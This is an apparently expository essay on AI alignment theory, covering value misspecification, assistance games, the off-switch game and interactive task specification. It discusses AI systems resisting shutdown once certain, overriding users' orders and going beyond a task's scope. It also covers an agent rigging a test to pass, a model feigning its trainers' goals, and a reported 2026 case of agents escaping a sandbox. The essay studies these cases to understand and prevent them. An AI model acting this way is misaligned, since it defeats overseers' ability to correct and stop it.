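For years this argument was about systems that nobody had built. Once language models could answer ordinary requests sensibly, people began to ask whether MIRI had been wrong about the difficulty.

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) separated three things that the debate had tended to conflate. An AI might *understand* human values, meaning it could predict what people would approve of. Someone might have an explicit, usable *function* that takes an outcome and returns how good or bad it is. An AI might also *care* about human values and act to promote them. Barnett accepted that MIRI had never expected superintelligent systems to lack understanding, and that GPT-4, the leading model of the time, hadn't shown that an AI would care. His claim was about the function,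 which an AI's understanding doesn't provide by itself. A silent or dishonest AI could understand values perfectly and be no use for judging outcomes, whereas anybody could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and usually get a reasonable answer. He thought GPT-4 was on the way to judging outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and that MIRI had expected such a function to be hard to get.

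There is good textual evidence that MIRI did expect that. Soares, of MIRI, wrote in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor." In a 2017 talk, he used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, calling it "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett predicted that near-future AI systems wouldn't fail dramatically on tasks like filling the cauldron.

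Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had mistaken the role of complexity in the argument. In a note added to the Outcome Pump story in May 2024, Yudkowsky says the story, which isn't about an AI, makes the point that human values take a lot of information to describe. This matters, he argues, because that information would have to go into an AI's goals, which is a separate and much harder task than getting it into the AI's predictions. He told Barnett that progress on prediction was like making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need them but is impossible for other reasons.

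One reason to expect this difference is that false beliefs lead to bad predictions. An AI with a wrong theory of chemistry will make bad predictions in chemistry and probably elsewhere, so training for general ability tends to remove the error. But an AI that wants the wrong thing can predict just as well as one that wants the right thing. Critics of MIRI answered that developers can correct wrong goals too, because they choose what training rewards and can penalize harmful behavior as easily as a factual error. MIRI's defenders replied that if developers want an AI that values diamonds, an AI that really wants to calculate digits of pi could earn the same rewards by working out what they are looking for.

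That reply is hard to test, because it concerns two systems that behave identically in training. It also applies only to a model that knows it is in training and plans around that, so it does not explain well why an ordinary assistant misbehaves today. Still, it shows why a model's good answers to questions about values are weak evidence about its motives.

In another exchange, about how useful the function is, one side argued that a programmer with a language model no longer has to describe human values in code, because a short instruction to ask the model what is good will do. A skeptic replied that an instruction to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and nobody thinks that solves the problem. The comparison is a bit unfair, since a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model can read the whole plan in seconds.

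A more serious difficulty, which Barnett says the early discussions emphasized, is that a powerful search looks for extreme cases. Suppose a model misjudges only one plan in a thousand. A person who brings it ten plans will probably never notice. A system that searches a million plans for the highest score will encounter about a thousand misjudged ones, and any that the model rates far too highly will go to the top. Judgment as good as an average person's may therefore be enough for answering requests but not for an unlimited search.

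Both sides of the historical question can find support in a MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes. The agenda calls it "implausible if not impossible" to write out an operator's full intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks. It proposes that systems learn these intentions from data instead, which is roughly what language models went on to do. But it also warns that figuring out the intended goal isn't enough. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't give up contraception. MIRI evidently worried about both specification and motivation, and language models have brought much more progress on specification.

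A year later, Barnett put his point more simply. Around 2015, he wrote, many people expected a general AI to pursue a subtly wrong goal to its logical extreme, but language models usually do what their users meant. His claim covers behavior as well as understanding, so the reply that understanding was always going to be easy doesn't answer it. He leaves open how often models that can take actions fail to do what their users meant, and how badly.

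### What developers tell their models

Language models also weaken Bensinger's argument about timing. Developers train a model to behave as an assistant only after it has learned from human writing what people usually mean. By then, the developers can describe the behavior they want in English, and the model has a decent idea of what the description refers to.

In its constitution for Claude, which describes how its models should behave, Anthropic tells the model to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to pay attention to underlying goals and unstated standards. In its equivalent, the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as the wording, and to stay within the agreed scope of a task.

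Suppose a programmer asks a model to make a failing test pass. A test is a small program that checks whether a larger one works. The model would interpret the request too literally if it changed the test to always pass, and too liberally if it redesigned the larger program because it preferred another structure. The programmer also expects, without saying so, that the fix will use the same programming language as the rest of the code and won't break anything else.

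Following these rules takes abilities from several of Yudkowsky's levels. A model needs only general background knowledge, the second level, to see that nobody wants a broken program. It has to infer the programmer's purpose, as at the fourth level (DWIKIM), to see that she wants working code and not just a passing test. The warning against liberal readings applies mostly to the fifth level, where a system predicts that the user would change her mind. If the model thinks the whole program is a mistake, it should normally tell her and leave the program alone.

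The levels rank what a system knows, so none of them determines its scope, which is the limit on what it may do. While repairing the test, the model might notice a slow database and correctly predict that the programmer would like a faster one, but she asked only about the test. She may have promised a colleague not to touch the database this week, and even if she hasn't, she won't think to check for a change she didn't request.

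Neither understanding an instruction nor having a written rule gives a model a motive to follow it. A model could explain the rule about scope perfectly and still break it if its training rewarded finishing tasks more strongly than staying within scope. Judging whether developers have succeeded requires looking at what their models do.

### When agents go beyond the request

Nobody has a standard way to measure this yet. The benchmark that Schneier and Raghavan want would produce a "Genie coefficient", a measure of the gap between what a user asked an AI to do and what it did. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality.

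An AI system can fail in two distinct ways when it acts on an instruction. In a "Dionysus" failure, named after the god who granted King Midas his golden touch, the system follows the wording of the instruction but produces a result the user never intended. For example, if asked to deal with spam calls, it might have the carrier change the user's phone number. In a "golem" failure, the system gets the user what they wanted but does damage in the process. If asked for a concert ticket, it might rent servers to pose as millions of buyers in the virtual queue, which crowds out everyone else. Both failures can occur in the same task. These categories exclude ordinary incompetence, such as returning the second quarter's figures when asked for the third's, and attacks in which an outsider tricks the system.

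Their standard is what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean, so scoring needs human judges. Test tasks would contain tempting shortcuts, and some would be impossible to complete honestly. The scorers would weight failures by the harm they would cause and look at a system's worst behavior instead of its best. They would also run the same model in several *harnesses*, the surrounding software that gives it tools and controls how freely it can act, to find out which limits work.

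The score would be misleading on its own, as Schneier and Raghavan warn. Suppose one agent completes 90 tasks out of 100 and commits five genie failures, while another answers every request with more clarifying questions and completes none. The second agent would rank first because it commits no genie failures. An agent that stalled or refused would also score well. Reporting completed tasks alongside failures would expose the useless agent, but it wouldn't distinguish helpful questions from needless ones.

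These two kinds of failure are harder to fix because they describe results, not causes. The agent that changes the phone number may have misread the request, believing the user would be happy with a new number. Or it may have had all the information it needed to predict her annoyance, and taken the quickest route to ending the calls. The ticket agent may not have realized that posing as a million buyers was unacceptable, or it may have known this and gone ahead. A better user model would help when an agent misreads the user, but would do little when it understands what she wants and disregards it.

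One way to investigate whether a model misread a request is to show the same model the request and the plan in a fresh conversation, and ask whether the user would want the plan carried out. If the model approves, it probably misread the request. If it objects to a plan it carried out earlier, lack of knowledge is a poor explanation. Even then, the model may have failed to apply its knowledge while working on the task, which is different from considering the user's wishes and overriding them.

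An agent is less likely to misread an explicit prohibition, so the agents that used forbidden tools under pressure are more worrying than one that orders the wrong coffee. In a larger incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *The Register*, OpenAI admitted that the agents had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. If they knew they were supposed to stay inside, they disregarded that limit, perhaps to get a better score. But their task was to attack computers, and some may not have distinguished the permitted targets from the rest.

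The incident also matters for how to build a Genie benchmark. Schneier and Raghavan want to let agents misbehave inside a safe, isolated copy of a real system. A reader who commented on their essay doubted that the isolation would work, and cited the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI had deliberately switched off the models' usual safeguards for the test. Testing whether agents would exceed their instructions still requires giving them the chance to do so, but the test environment needs protection against that behavior.

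When a user states the scope of a task outright, going outside it is harder to excuse as a reasonable guess about an incomplete request. But an agent can still misread the stated limit. For example, an agent with permission to change a test server might treat a database as part of that server when the database also holds customers' records. A more exact statement of the limit could prevent that mistake, but it would not help if the agent had correctly identified the database as off-limits and changed it anyway.

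## The user's meaning as a hidden quantity to be inferred

In the dispute over the dopamine drip, the programmers' protest could change the system's plans only if the system's goal was whatever they had meant by happiness. In 2018 Rohin Shah, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, tried to turn this idea into a definition. A "do what we mean" system optimizes a *latent variable*, which it can't observe directly, and treats the written objective as evidence about that variable, whereas a "do what we say" system optimizes the written objective itself.

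A system can infer the user's meaning without keeping explicit probabilities. Shah also counted iterated distillation and amplification, a proposed way of training an AI on the decisions of a person who has AI assistants, as an example of this approach. Its aim is implicit in how that person decides, and nobody states it in full.

Shah later called the definition flawed because far too many systems fit it. A program that searches a maze for treasure fits because its reward depends on a hidden location, but it isn't doing what anybody means. The same is true of any partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard mathematical model of acting step by step without seeing everything that matters. What such a system pursues depends on how it connects the hidden variable to its observations. Suppose two systems try to learn which meals a diner enjoys. One relies on what the diner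 says after eating, and the other on how long the diner stays at the table. The second will overrate meals from slow kitchens, because the diner spends longer at the table waiting for them.

Shah came to prefer three principles from *Human Compatible*, a book by CHAI's founder, Stuart Russell. Under these principles, the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and its evidence about them comes from human behavior. Shah doubted that any definition based on what a system is "optimizing" could be precise enough to guide alignment work. He still thought the idea was useful for building formal models, several of which already existed.

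### What a written objective reveals

In one such model, a designer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet only dirt and grass, so she writes a reward function, a formula for scoring the robot's behavior, that favors short routes and penalizes grass. She never thinks of lava, so when the robot meets some, it has no reason to go around if it takes her formula literally.

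Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat Alice's formula as an observation about what she wants. They assume that designers tend to write formulas that produce good behavior *in the environment they had in mind*. Let *s* be the objective Alice stated and *w* a candidate for the one she really has. Let F(s) describe the route that a robot following *s* would take on her training map, for example by counting the squares of each terrain. Objectives are weighted sums of these features, so w·F(s) is how good that route is if *w* is what she wants. The inference then takes three steps:

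1. The probability that Alice would state *s* if she wanted *w* is P(s | w) = exp(β w·F(s)) / Z(w). The number β measures her skill as a designer. At zero she picks a formula at random, and at high values she nearly always picks one of the best.
2. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·F(s′)) over every formula s′ she could have written, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Bayes' rule gives P(w | s) ∝ P(s | w) × P(w), where P(w) is how likely the robot thought *w* before it saw the formula.

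Suppose the training map has two routes, one over five squares of dirt and the other over three squares of grass, and Alice's formula sends the robot over the dirt. If each square of dirt is worth −1 to her and each square of grass −3, the routes are worth −5 and −9. If every square is worth −1, they are worth −5 and −3. Let β be 1, and suppose she could have written only two formulas, one for each route. She would choose the dirt formula 98% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. A robot that initially considered the two cases equally likely would now be 89% confident that she prefers dirt to grass.

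Two candidates might assign the same values to dirt and grass but value a square of lava at +10 and −10. No route on the training map crosses lava, so every formula Alice could have written does equally well under both. Her choice therefore leaves the odds between them even. The robot has learned how she values grass, and also that her formula contains no information about lava.

The robot still needs a way to use that uncertainty. On a new map, a short route crosses two squares of dirt and one of lava, and a long route crosses eight of dirt. The long route is worth −8, and the short one is worth either 8 or −12, for an average of −2. A robot that maximizes the average therefore drives through the lava, just as it would without any uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the plan with the best worst case, which here is the long route.

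In the simulations, 5% of the new terrain was lava. The inferring robot drove into it less often than a robot that followed the formula literally, even when the inferring robot had no lava detector and only 50 raw numbers describing each square. Both robots did worse when Alice's formula relied on a classifier trained on dirt, grass and targets. The classifier could mislabel lava as the target, which led the literal robot astray. The inferring robot had the harder task of using weighted sums of the raw numbers to explain routes planned from the classifier's labels. In another version, two sensors agreed during training, but lava later registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. The inferring robot went to the square that both sensors identified as the target.

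The method is close to Grice's account of conversation, as the paper points out. The robot, like a listener working out an implicature, considers what Alice would have written if she had wanted something else, but it also considers the situation she was writing for. Suppose a traveler who has flown only direct routes so far tells her booking system to take the cheapest flight. The first time the cheapest flight has a fourteen-hour overnight stop, her rule is weak evidence that she would accept it.

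Because it plans for the worst case, the robot also avoids pleasant surprises. It would steer around a giant pot of gold if Alice had never mentioned gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to solving this problem, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) built on the same inference.

More basically, the candidates have to include the true objective or something close to it. If the robot represents terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, there may be no weighting of the three colors that captures Alice's dislike of lava. The robot could then become confident in the best candidate even though all of them are poor.

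### The assistance game

Unlike Alice, who writes one formula and leaves, the user of a task AI stays and keeps acting alongside it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a two-player game in which a human and a robot share one reward. Researchers now usually call this an *assistance game*.

The game consists of a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward. The reward depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ, which stands for what the human wants. Only the human observes θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act. Both players try to maximize the same total reward, so it helps both if the human teaches and the robot learns, although neither is a goal in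 itself.

The longer name refers to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches behavior and works out what reward the behavior serves. Used alone, this method has two flaws. First, a robot that adopts the preferences it observes might learn to want coffee for itself, when it should want its owner to have some. Making the human's reward the robot's fixed objective easily fixes this. Second, the method assumes people act as efficiently as they can, but acting efficiently is often a poor way to teach. Someone showing a robot how to make coffee should point out where the spare beans are, even though she doesn't need them today.

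A numerical example shows how a person can do better by teaching the robot what she wants. She makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot learns only that θ is above 0.5, so if it began with every value equally likely, it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, a robot that expects her to teach will infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items are then worth 0.04 less, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

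This works only if the robot knows she is teaching. In this example, a robot that expected efficient behavior would make the same inference from one of each, but in larger tasks the two robots can interpret the same action very differently.

### The off-switch game

A system that treats the user's behavior as evidence has a reason to accept being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) work out how strong that reason is. In their model, a robot with a planned action can take it immediately without consulting the human, tell the human the plan and wait for permission, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

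Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. The last column of the table is the average over both cases.

| What the robot does | If the action is good (80%) | If the action is bad (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | +10 | −30 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for a user who always decides correctly | +10 | 0 | 8 |
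| Waits for a user who is wrong one time in ten | +9 | −3 | 6.6 |
| Waits for a user who flips a coin | +5 | −15 | 1 |

Waiting for the well-informed user is worth 6 more than acting, because she blocks a loss of 30 that would otherwise occur a fifth of the time. This gain is the *value of information*, the improvement in the expected result from learning an answer before acting. The robot learns from her decision whether the action is good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational user never does worse than the alternatives, and does better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

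The advantage of waiting shrinks if the user makes mistakes. If she is wrong a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 8 − 14*e*. That stays above 2 until she is wrong about 43% of the time, so in this example the robot should defer even to fairly poor judgment. The coin-flipper's answers carry no information, so the robot does better to act than to wait for them.

The paper's example of a bad judge is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car. The car assigns a high probability to the goal of driving safely to preschool, and the toddler can't tell when it is driving badly, so an off switch within reach would make the journey more dangerous.

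Later papers relaxed the earlier paper's assumptions about the user. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human error and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon model a user with limited rationality who sends messages about her preferences to the system. They again find that the system leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the user wants.

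Too much uncertainty, though, makes a system less useful, because a robot with no idea what its user wants can't pick a sensible action to propose. In the original paper's calculations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified was more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the system stops being uncertain

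Now suppose the robot learns more and becomes certain that the action is worth +10. Acting at once is worth 10, and so is waiting for the user who always decides correctly, so deferring to her gains nothing. If the user is wrong one time in ten, waiting is worth only 9, and the robot does better to act without her. With that user, acting becomes the better choice once the robot is more than about 96% confident that the action is worth +10.

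Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI called this the problem of *fully updated deference*. A system has fully updated when it has taken in all the evidence it can get about its objective, including anything it could learn from the user's protest. After that, an order to stop can't change its estimate, so it no longer has a reason to obey. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 10/3/22* (2022) illustrates MIRI's objection with an AI whose programmers think they have made it pursue human preferences, but it actually plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color. The AI is uncertain about a human preference, but the color is all it needs to learn from people. Once it knows the color, it has no further use for their instructions.

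An AI system may not need to wait for the user's answer. In "The Off-Switch Game", the user's decision is the robot's only source of information, which the paper acknowledges as an important limit. A robot with other sources might disable the switch first, learn what it needs from them, and then decide what to do.

None of this is harmful if the system's conclusions are right, because it then overrides the user only when she is about to block something that would benefit her. The system is dangerous when it is confident and wrong, and two papers from 2017 show how that can happen.

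Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a programming error. A safe action is worth 1. A risky one is worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on θ, which only the user knows. There is a 10% chance that the code has a plus sign in place of a minus sign, which makes the system score the risky action as either 2 or 54. Both scores exceed 1, so the faulty system takes the risky action whatever the user orders and however much it learns about θ. In 5% of all cases, the system is faulty and the risky action is worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. The other 95% are worth at most 2 each and contribute at most 1.9, so the user's expected value is negative whatever she does.

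Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty system has no reason to obey it. Carey then hard-wires the system to shut down on command. The user can order the safe action and, if the system takes the risky one, shut it down before it does damage. A working system earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so the user's expected payoff is 0.9. But if the faulty system can reach its goal by a path where the switch doesn't work, it will take that path and the losses will return.

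Rewarding the system for shutting down causes a different problem, because even a healthy system then switches itself off and does no work. Carey also tries giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing, so that it should be indifferent between the two. This works when avoiding the switch leaves the system worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small benefit, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts.

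The system in Carey's example has a wrong formula, whereas the one in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) leaves out something the user cares about. The paper cites Teitelman's DWIM as an early example of software that follows a user's intent over the literal order, and sets out to measure the gains and losses from doing so. The paper's robot receives an order at each step, uses the orders to estimate the user's preferences, and takes the action its estimate favors.

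If the user always gives the best order, the best robot always obeys. If she makes mistakes, a robot with a correct model does better by sometimes disobeying, and over time it comes to obey only when her order is the best one. With a wrong model, it can do worse than a robot that always obeys. For example, a delivery robot might know only the travel times and tolls of three roads. The first is the fastest and cheapest, the third is the slowest and most expensive, and the second is exactly halfway between them on both. The user orders the robot to take the second because the other two pass a school. No weighting of time and money makes the second road the single best choice, so the robot treats her order as a mistake and drives past the school.

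Leaving features out made the simulated robots less obedient than they should have been. Adding irrelevant features made them more obedient, and they still eventually performed as well as possible. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few. They also suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model would have led it to the same action. If the actions often differ, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. In simulations with ten actions and a ten-order trial, this helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others.

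Carey found a gap in the test. Suppose a system can't distinguish a better action from a worse one and records both under the same name. During the trial it predicts the user's orders perfectly, but afterward it always performs the worse action. If the better action was shutting down, the system never shuts down.

### A literal stop command

Some defenders of assistance games don't think a refusal to shut down is necessarily a fault. Good parents don't obey a toddler who is angry enough to wish them dead, and a system that served our preferences would ignore some of our orders too. That seems right about an ideal system. But people most need an off switch when they suspect that the system isn't ideal, and this argument assumes that the system's judgment is sound. It is also unclear how to build an ideal system. Like extrapolated volition, the assistance game describes what people would want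 from a system without explaining how to give that aim to a powerful AI.

Another reply is to make the set of candidate objectives so broad that it must contain the true one. The results on extra features support broadening the set, but Carey argues that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is far beyond any computer. Designers would have to approximate, and the approximations could contain the same errors that the off switch is meant to guard against.

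Shah suggested combining the two kinds of system from his definition. A "do what we mean" core would run the system and usually do good things, while a "do what we say" layer around it would obey a few commands literally. If the user told the system to shut down, it would, even if the core was certain she was mistaken. Carey similarly proposed a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that watches for shutdown commands and overrides everything else. The rest of the system must have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and ideally a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thought such a design was feasible but didn't provide one.

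"Stop" is a good candidate for a literal reading because stopping usually leaves the world roughly as it was, whereas many bad plans would satisfy a literal reading of "cure cancer". But stopping can be dangerous for a car at speed or a robot halfway through an operation, so designers would have to decide in advance what counts as a safe stop. They would also have to decide who may give the command, since a strictly literal layer would obey anyone, including a toddler in the car. And a core with a bad objective could leave the layer intact but persuade the user never to use it.

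### From toy problems to Minecraft

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the required computation exponentially by using the fact that the human already knows the objective. It also dropped the assumption that the human is rational. Even so, studies in this line typically used about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting a particular kind of gemstone on a small grid.

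*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) moved to a game with about 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, while an AI assistant that has never seen the plan tries to help. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed, and lose a point for each mistake. The assistant needs to know little about the goal to dig out a foundation the person has outlined, but a lot to add the final decorations.

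PPO, a standard trial-and-error learning method, failed at this. Early in training, the assistant's guesses were mostly wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even the best of several modified versions built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, which mastered Go and chess by simulating sequences of moves, and separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. One part of its neural network estimates which block belongs at each location, another predicts what the person will do next, and the assistant uses both to plan ahead. Working with a simulated person, it built 27% of the house and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158, while the share of the house completed rose from 71% to 80%.

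The team also trained an assistant to imitate an expert human helper. This method resembles the first stage of turning a language model into a chatbot. With a more realistic simulated person, the imitator built about 3% of the house and AssistanceZero built 26%. Real players built the same house with each assistant and rated its helpfulness out of 5. The imitator averaged 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and an expert human 4.0. Players needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and they liked how it learned from corrections. For example, when it had built walls too high and the player broke off a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

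The simulated person had to be fairly lifelike for this to work. Simulated people trained only to earn the most points were the worst at predicting real players, although earlier theory often assumed that people are rational apart from random noise. They finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, whereas real players finished 42%. The team got the best results by combining imitation of real players with planning, using recordings of only five people.

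These results show that a system can infer a complicated goal from behavior and give useful help before it knows the whole goal. They provide less evidence about fully updated deference, because the player has no off switch and the assistant never faces a goal that its model leaves out. A Minecraft house is a grid of blocks, and the model can represent every such grid. To reduce noise, one training variant rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, and the team warns that this could teach it to stop the player from building.

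Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to train a language model this way, though they haven't tested it. The model's actions would be its messages, and the hidden objective would be a written description of a task. A second language model would play the user, and a third would read the description and judge whether the conversation had completed the task. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards single responses that people rate highly, so it gives little reward for asking questions and can reward making poor work look good. In the assistance game, a question could lead to a higher reward several messages later, and the model couldn't earn reward just by fooling the simulated user, because a separate model judges the result. The training would still depend on how closely the simulated user behaves like a real one, and on whether the written descriptions include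 what people leave unsaid.

Even a system with a perfect model of the user could learn only so much from behavior. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this limit an inference ceiling, and it arises when every action that is best for one goal is also best for another. Suppose a cook may be making bread or pancakes, and the system thinks each equally likely. For bread, the only sensible first step is to take out the flour. For pancakes, flour and eggs are equally good first steps, and she picks one at random. If she takes out the flour, the probability of bread rises to two thirds, and it would rise no further if she were more rational. If both goals had exactly the same best first steps, the probability wouldn't change at all, as with Alice's lava. The paper analyzes a solution in which the human acts partly to teach the system, and the system interprets her actions accordingly.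 The cook could also tell the system that she is making bread.

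## Specifying a task through dialogue

A cook who says she is making bread tells the system more than it could learn by watching her take out the flour. But most tasks take more than one sentence to explain, and the user may not know at the start which details the system needs. *Interactive specification* means defining a task through instructions, examples, questions and plan checks instead of one complete initial statement.

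Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* describes what such an exchange must achieve. From whatever the user provides, a task AI must identify which outcomes would fulfill the task and find an acceptable plan for reaching one of them without bad side effects. The user must also be able to verify, by asking further questions, that the plan is acceptable. A system whose plans were always good would still fall short if nobody could confirm it. The problem concerns only communication, so solving it wouldn't give a system any motive to carry out the approved plan.

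### Painting every car pink

Yudkowsky's example is a request to paint all the cars on Earth pink and do nothing else. The user might begin by holding up a photo of a pink car and saying "do this". The system receives only a grid of colored pixels, so it could take the goal to be more pink in its camera image, or more photos from the user. Words would help, but Arbital's *Task identification problem* notes that some designs might accept only labeled examples. If the user teaches such a system "glove" by pressing a button at each glove, it may instead learn "whatever makes the user press the button". A system with a good model of the user needs fewer examples, because it knows that people who ask for pink cars don't want pink photographs, but it still can't know which shade the user has picked.

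Next, the system describes the result it understands her to want. Read literally, the request allows painting everything pink so that no car is missed, or using cheap white paint under pink lamps. The system uses general knowledge about people to rule out both, and to keep the windshields clear without her having to mention them. She still has to read the description, because a system that has misunderstood her can't find the mistake by rereading its own words.

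If all her examples were sedans, it is still unclear whether "car" includes vans. This is an inductive ambiguity, meaning that more than one reasonably simple concept fits what the user provided. The system can resolve a question without asking her if nearly everyone would answer it the same way. She may never have considered whether to repaint ambulances, whose colors help other drivers recognize them, in which case even a perfect record of her opinions wouldn't contain the answer.

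The system then proposes a plan. It can predict from its user model that she would reject poisonous paint, but it needs chemistry to know which paints are poisonous. When she questions the plan, a system that models her beliefs can volunteer what she doesn't expect, for instance that each car will be off the road for two days. Her own questions also matter, because the system uses the same model to plan and to choose what to volunteer. If that model omits people who live in their cars, so will the plan and the explanation, but she might ask about them.

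The system could also skip the question if it predicts that she will approve. This saves her time, but the prediction isn't an independent check, because it comes from the same model.

The dialogue continues after the user gives her approval, because the work may turn up things that neither she nor the system foresaw. For example, the paint might peel in desert heat, or the job might need a new kind of machine that she never approved. The user model helps the system decide which surprises to report, but the system has to inspect the cars to discover that the paint is peeling.

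Finally, she may want to stop the task partway through. If the painting machines build copies of themselves, switching off the central system leaves the copies running. Arbital calls a plan abortable if the user can halt it at any point and the work done so far and the steps for stopping together have little impact. Each machine would therefore need its own off switch from the beginning. A good user model makes an abort less likely to be needed, but the abort has to work when the model is wrong.

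### Checking large effects

A system could decide what to show the user by reporting every large effect of its plan. Arbital's *low impact* explains that this is appealing because "big" may be a much simpler concept than "bad", which depends on everything people care about. A system that had never learned why people value ambulances could still report that its plan takes all of them off the road for two days.

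Nobody has a good definition of "big", though. Counting the things an action affects doesn't work, because even twitching a thumb has a tiny gravitational effect on distant atoms, so every plan gets the same score. Weather magnifies small disturbances, so painting a car and deliberately causing a hurricane might both count as rearranging the atmosphere. Counting only foreseeable effects would distinguish the two, but it might excuse releasing a poison when nobody can predict who will breathe it. Another approach is to compare the plan with a world in which the system does nothing, but if a second system is ready to take over the job, each system's plan can count as changing almost nothing.

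A system that tries to *minimize* its impact might also cure cancer and then kill enough people to keep the death rate where it was. As a fallback, the article suggests using the impact measure only to sort a plan's effects by size, so that the system can report the largest to the operators. The system then has less reason to cancel effects out, although it might still try to influence which ones the operators allow.

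The size of an effect is also a poor guide to how harmful it is. An AI asked to repaint the world's cars would have an enormous effect that the user wanted, and if it ran over a pedestrian while doing so, that effect would be tiny by most physical measures. The rule can catch disasters that the user never thought to forbid, but it can't replace knowledge of what people value.

It also takes up people's time. In a discussion below the article, one participant imagines ten checkers who can each do four detailed checks and forty quick ones a day. With 440 checks in total, they would miss a catastrophic effect ranked 1,000th on the list. The other participant prefers a system that learns to predict which changes people would call problematic. If it can recognize big changes, and 1% of them matter, it can at least give each one a 1% chance of mattering. But if a plan has 5,000 big effects, about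 50 of them would matter, and the ten checkers would need more than eleven days to look at every effect once. A better predictor would shorten the list. The first participant worries that a predictor trained on a weak system's plans would fail on those of a cleverer system, which might have been optimized to look harmless.

### Writing everything down first

The alternative to dialogue is to write a full specification in advance. Other people can review it before work starts, and the user can compare the result with it afterward. But the user has to anticipate what the system will get wrong. Suppose a job has 20 open details and the system would guess 17 of them correctly. A user who writes the specification first doesn't know which three the system would get wrong, so she has to cover all 20. In a conversation, the system can ask about just those three, though it won't ask about any where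 it is confident in its wrong guess.

*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* gives dialogue a larger role, proposing "do what I mean and check" as the central goal of the first artificial general intelligences. One reason is that developers would then not have to specify human values precisely and permanently. They could work with the system to keep it aligned as it took on harder tasks.

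*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of specifying preferences, with 388 participants. The tasks were recommending articles, judging when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which email addresses a website should accept. Some participants wrote a short paragraph about their preferences. Others spent five minutes with GPT-4, which asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented cases for them to judge. Participants then judged new cases, and GPT-4 estimated the probability that each participant would answer yes.

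The dialogues predicted people's answers better than the paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs in all three tasks, though the moral task had too few participants to establish this. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing. The advantage is modest and concerns narrow preferences that a person can convey in five minutes.

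### When a task arrives in pieces

A model can get better information from a conversation than from a paragraph and still produce worse work, if it uses the information badly. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. One of the instructions is a school problem about Jay, who wants 60 snowballs, makes 20 an hour and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. The answer is 5 hours, because he gains only 12 an hour. In the split version, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies one fact at a time, with the melting last. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will say 3 hours.

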